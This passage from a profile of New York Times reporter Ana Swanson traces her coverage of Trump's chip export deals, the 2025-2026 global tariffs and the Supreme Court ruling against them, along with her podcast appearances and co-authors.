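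The reversals continued in August 2025, when Trump agreed to let the chip companies sell to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that they saw the deal as a one-off product of his trade negotiations. By December he had reopened a channel for more powerful chips, which Washington had once treated as untouchable, according to The New York Times' *From chips to security, China is getting much of what it wants*. When a president is willing to trade export controls for minerals, a visit or a share of sales, they become a bargaining tool much like tariffs, which is a good reason for the same reporter to cover both.

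### The global tariffs and the Supreme Court

Trump's second round of tariffs was far wider than the one Swanson had covered from 2018 to 2020. She explained much of it on The Daily, The Times's news podcast. ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of ana swanson* lists seven episodes with her between September 2024 and February 2026, one about Nvidia's chips and six about tariffs.

The first of the six, in December 2024, covered whether tariffs had worked in Trump's first term and how they compared with Biden's approach. By then free trade had lost many of its defenders in both parties. Swanson wrote in an article comparing Trump with his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, that the view of tariffs as inefficient had largely fallen out of fashion since 2016. Asharq Al-Awsat republished the article.

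In early February 2025 she discussed the last-minute talks in which Canada and Mexico won a one-month delay in tariffs by promising to do more about drugs and migrants. Two weeks later she explained why Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, believed that tariffs would make America prosperous.

On April 2 Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on nearly all of America's trading partners. Some investors and supporters hoped he was using them as leverage to open foreign markets, and Britain's deal in May, the first to be reached, gave this view some support. Swanson examined it in a later article, *Tariffs or Deals?*, whose headline suggested that Trump seemed content to keep the punishing rates. By July she was reporting that he posted blunt letters to foreign governments on social media and made changes so late in negotiations that partners did not know what he would do next.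 The events of those months can support both views, because a threat only works as leverage if the president is willing to carry it out.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs, ruling that he had exceeded his authority by imposing them under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. Trump responded with a new global tariff, which he said he would raise to 15 percent. Three days after the ruling, Swanson appeared on The Daily with Tyler Pager, a White House correspondent, and the columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin to explain what would come next.

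That August, Feng (2026) reported for NPR in *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* that tariffs and export controls were the administration's main tools of economic security and that neither was working very well. In November the administration announced that it planned to put new tariffs on goods from 14 large trading partners, among them China and the European Union. Chinese goods would be taxed most heavily, at 20 percent for most products, according to PBS News' *How Trump's newest tariffs could impact Americans and the economy* (2026). Tighter controls on exports of high-end chips accompanied the tariffs, according to *US steps up economic war against China* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the policy.

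### Her role and co-authors

In February 2026 The Daily introduced Swanson as a reporter in Washington who covers trade and international economics. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research centre that hosted her in April 2023, described her beat in the same terms. UC San Diego calls her a correspondent. None of these descriptions mentions chips, although chips had by then taken up a large part of her work.

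Swanson also wrote with Fu, her co-author on the smuggling investigation, about forced labour concerns over Chinese shopping sites. She and Vivian Wang, a China correspondent, covered a meeting between Xi Jinping and Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state. In January 2025, she and Jenny Gross wrote about how Trump's plan for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, could affect trade in Danish goods. A Politico health reporter recommended the article, whose headline mentioned Ozempic, Lego bricks and hearing aids, on a health policy podcast.
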